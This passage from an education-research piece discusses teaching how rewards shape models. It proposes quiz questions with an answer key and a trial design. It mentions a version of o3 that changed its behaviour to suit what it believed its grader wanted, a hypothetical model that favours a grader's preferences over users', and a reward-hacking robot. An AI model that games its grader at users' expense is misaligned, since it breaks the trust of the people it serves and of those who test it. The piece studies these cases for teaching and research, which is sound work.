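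The simpler message that models never want reward would replace one error with another. Like the original belief, it is a conclusion about every model drawn from a description of how training works. It also conflicts with the tests in which a late copy of o3 changed its behaviour according to what it believed the grader wanted. Someone who believed this message might see no point in running such tests, or might trust a model to work just as carefully when nobody is grading it. If they later heard about a model that did seek its grader's approval, they might decide that everything they had learned about training was wrong.

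A better short version would be "Rewards change a model's behavior, and we can learn its goals only by testing it." Even this is slightly too strong, because test results may be consistent with several different goals.

Students may also need practice in judging when it is reasonable to talk about goals. Learning when intuitive explanations apply helped students in Hartelt and Martens's evolution experiment, and a similar exercise might help here, though this too is an extrapolation. Students could discuss statements like these:

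- "The developers rewarded short answers because they wanted to save people time." This is a reasonable explanation if the developers really had that purpose.
- "Short answers scored higher, so training made them more common." This describes the mechanism without mentioning a goal.
- "The model gives short answers because it wants reward." This needs evidence about the particular model.
- "The model learned to give short answers because it needed to." This doesn't explain how the need changed the model.

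### A diagnostic question

To find out whether such a text works, researchers would need to know how people reach their conclusions as well as what they conclude. A suitable question might be:

> Developers train a model to solve maths problems. Each correct answer earns a reward of 1, and each wrong answer earns 0. After training, the model solves almost every problem. What can you conclude about the model's goal?
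>
> - A: It wants to earn rewards.
> - B: It wants to give correct answers.
> - C: It wants to please its developers, because it learned from the rewards what they like.
> - D: It can't have a goal.
> - E: This result doesn't settle whether it has a goal or what the goal is.
>
> Why did you choose that answer, and what test could help you find out more?

Option C reflects a mistake that people make when they train agents themselves. According to research cited in *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), people tend to use rewards as messages, as if the agent would work out what they meant. For example, someone might reward a robot for every step towards a door to signal that it's going the right way. If there is no penalty for stepping back, the robot may learn to walk back and forth and collect the reward repeatedly.

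The best answer is E, but someone could choose it for a bad reason. In *A Structured Unplugged Approach for Foundational AI Literacy in Primary Education* (2025), about 70% of pupils answered correctly after a series of AI lessons, but only 57% gave a valid justification. The table shows how researchers might interpret different answers to the question about the maths model.

| Answer | Reason given | What it suggests |
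|---|---|---|
| A | "It got rewards, so it learned to want them." | The mistake that the text is meant to correct |
| B | "That's what they trained it to do." | An inference from the developers' purpose |
| D | "It never sees the reward." | Overcorrection, since a model could still have a goal |
| E | "Nobody can ever know what an AI wants." | General scepticism |
| E | "A model that wanted rewards and one that wanted correct answers would both do this." | Understanding |

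A second question would help to identify the sceptics. It could describe a model that uses whichever coding style it believes its grader prefers, even when it believes users want the opposite. The model switches styles when researchers reverse these beliefs, and it also follows the grader's preferences over users' in many other kinds of task. The best answer this time is that the model probably seeks the grader's approval. Someone who again says that the evidence is inconclusive may have learned to be cautious without learning what would count as evidence.

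### A trial of the text

Researchers could randomly assign people to read one of four texts of about the same length:

1. The sample refutation text.
2. An ordinary explanation with the same facts about training and testing, but without the mistaken belief or its rejection.
3. A version of the sample that leaves out the possibility that some models seek high scores and how to test for it, with more detail on the mechanism instead.
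4. A passage on an unrelated subject, such as how computers store photographs.

Comparing the sample with the ordinary explanation would show whether stating and rejecting the belief helps. Comparing it with the third text would show whether mentioning models that do seek high scores prevents people from concluding that no model does. The unrelated passage would show how much people improve just by taking the test twice.

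The trial should include enough people who hold the belief at the start. Corbett and Tangen (2025) did this in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, a preregistered experiment with 375 people who held strong misconceptions about psychology. Each participant talked to an AI about their own misconception, read a textbook-style refutation, or had a neutral conversation with an AI. Researchers could also include an AI tutor in a trial about training, but people might treat what the tutor says about itself as evidence of models' goals.

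If the sample text worked as well as the average refutation text in science, it would improve scores by 0.37 standard deviations compared with an ordinary explanation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.37² ≈ 115 people

in each group, or 460 in all. If a third of them dropped out before the final test, the trial would have to start with about 690. An effect half as large would require four times as many people. The figure of 0.37 comes from other subjects, so the researchers might run a small pilot study first.

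Participants would answer questions before reading, straight afterwards and about three months later. The later tests should use new cases, such as a robot that sorts rubbish or a program that recommends films, so that people can't succeed by remembering the text. At least one case should involve a model whose developers trained it to be honest, to see whether readers also become more careful about inferring a model's goal from its developers' purpose. The people who score the written reasons shouldn't know which text each participant read.

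The final test could put half of the participants under time pressure. Time pressure brought out purpose-based thinking even in physical scientists, so these participants may go back to saying that the model wants reward. It is unknown whether old ideas about AI persist in this way. They may be easier to change than ideas about animals, since most people have held them for much less time.
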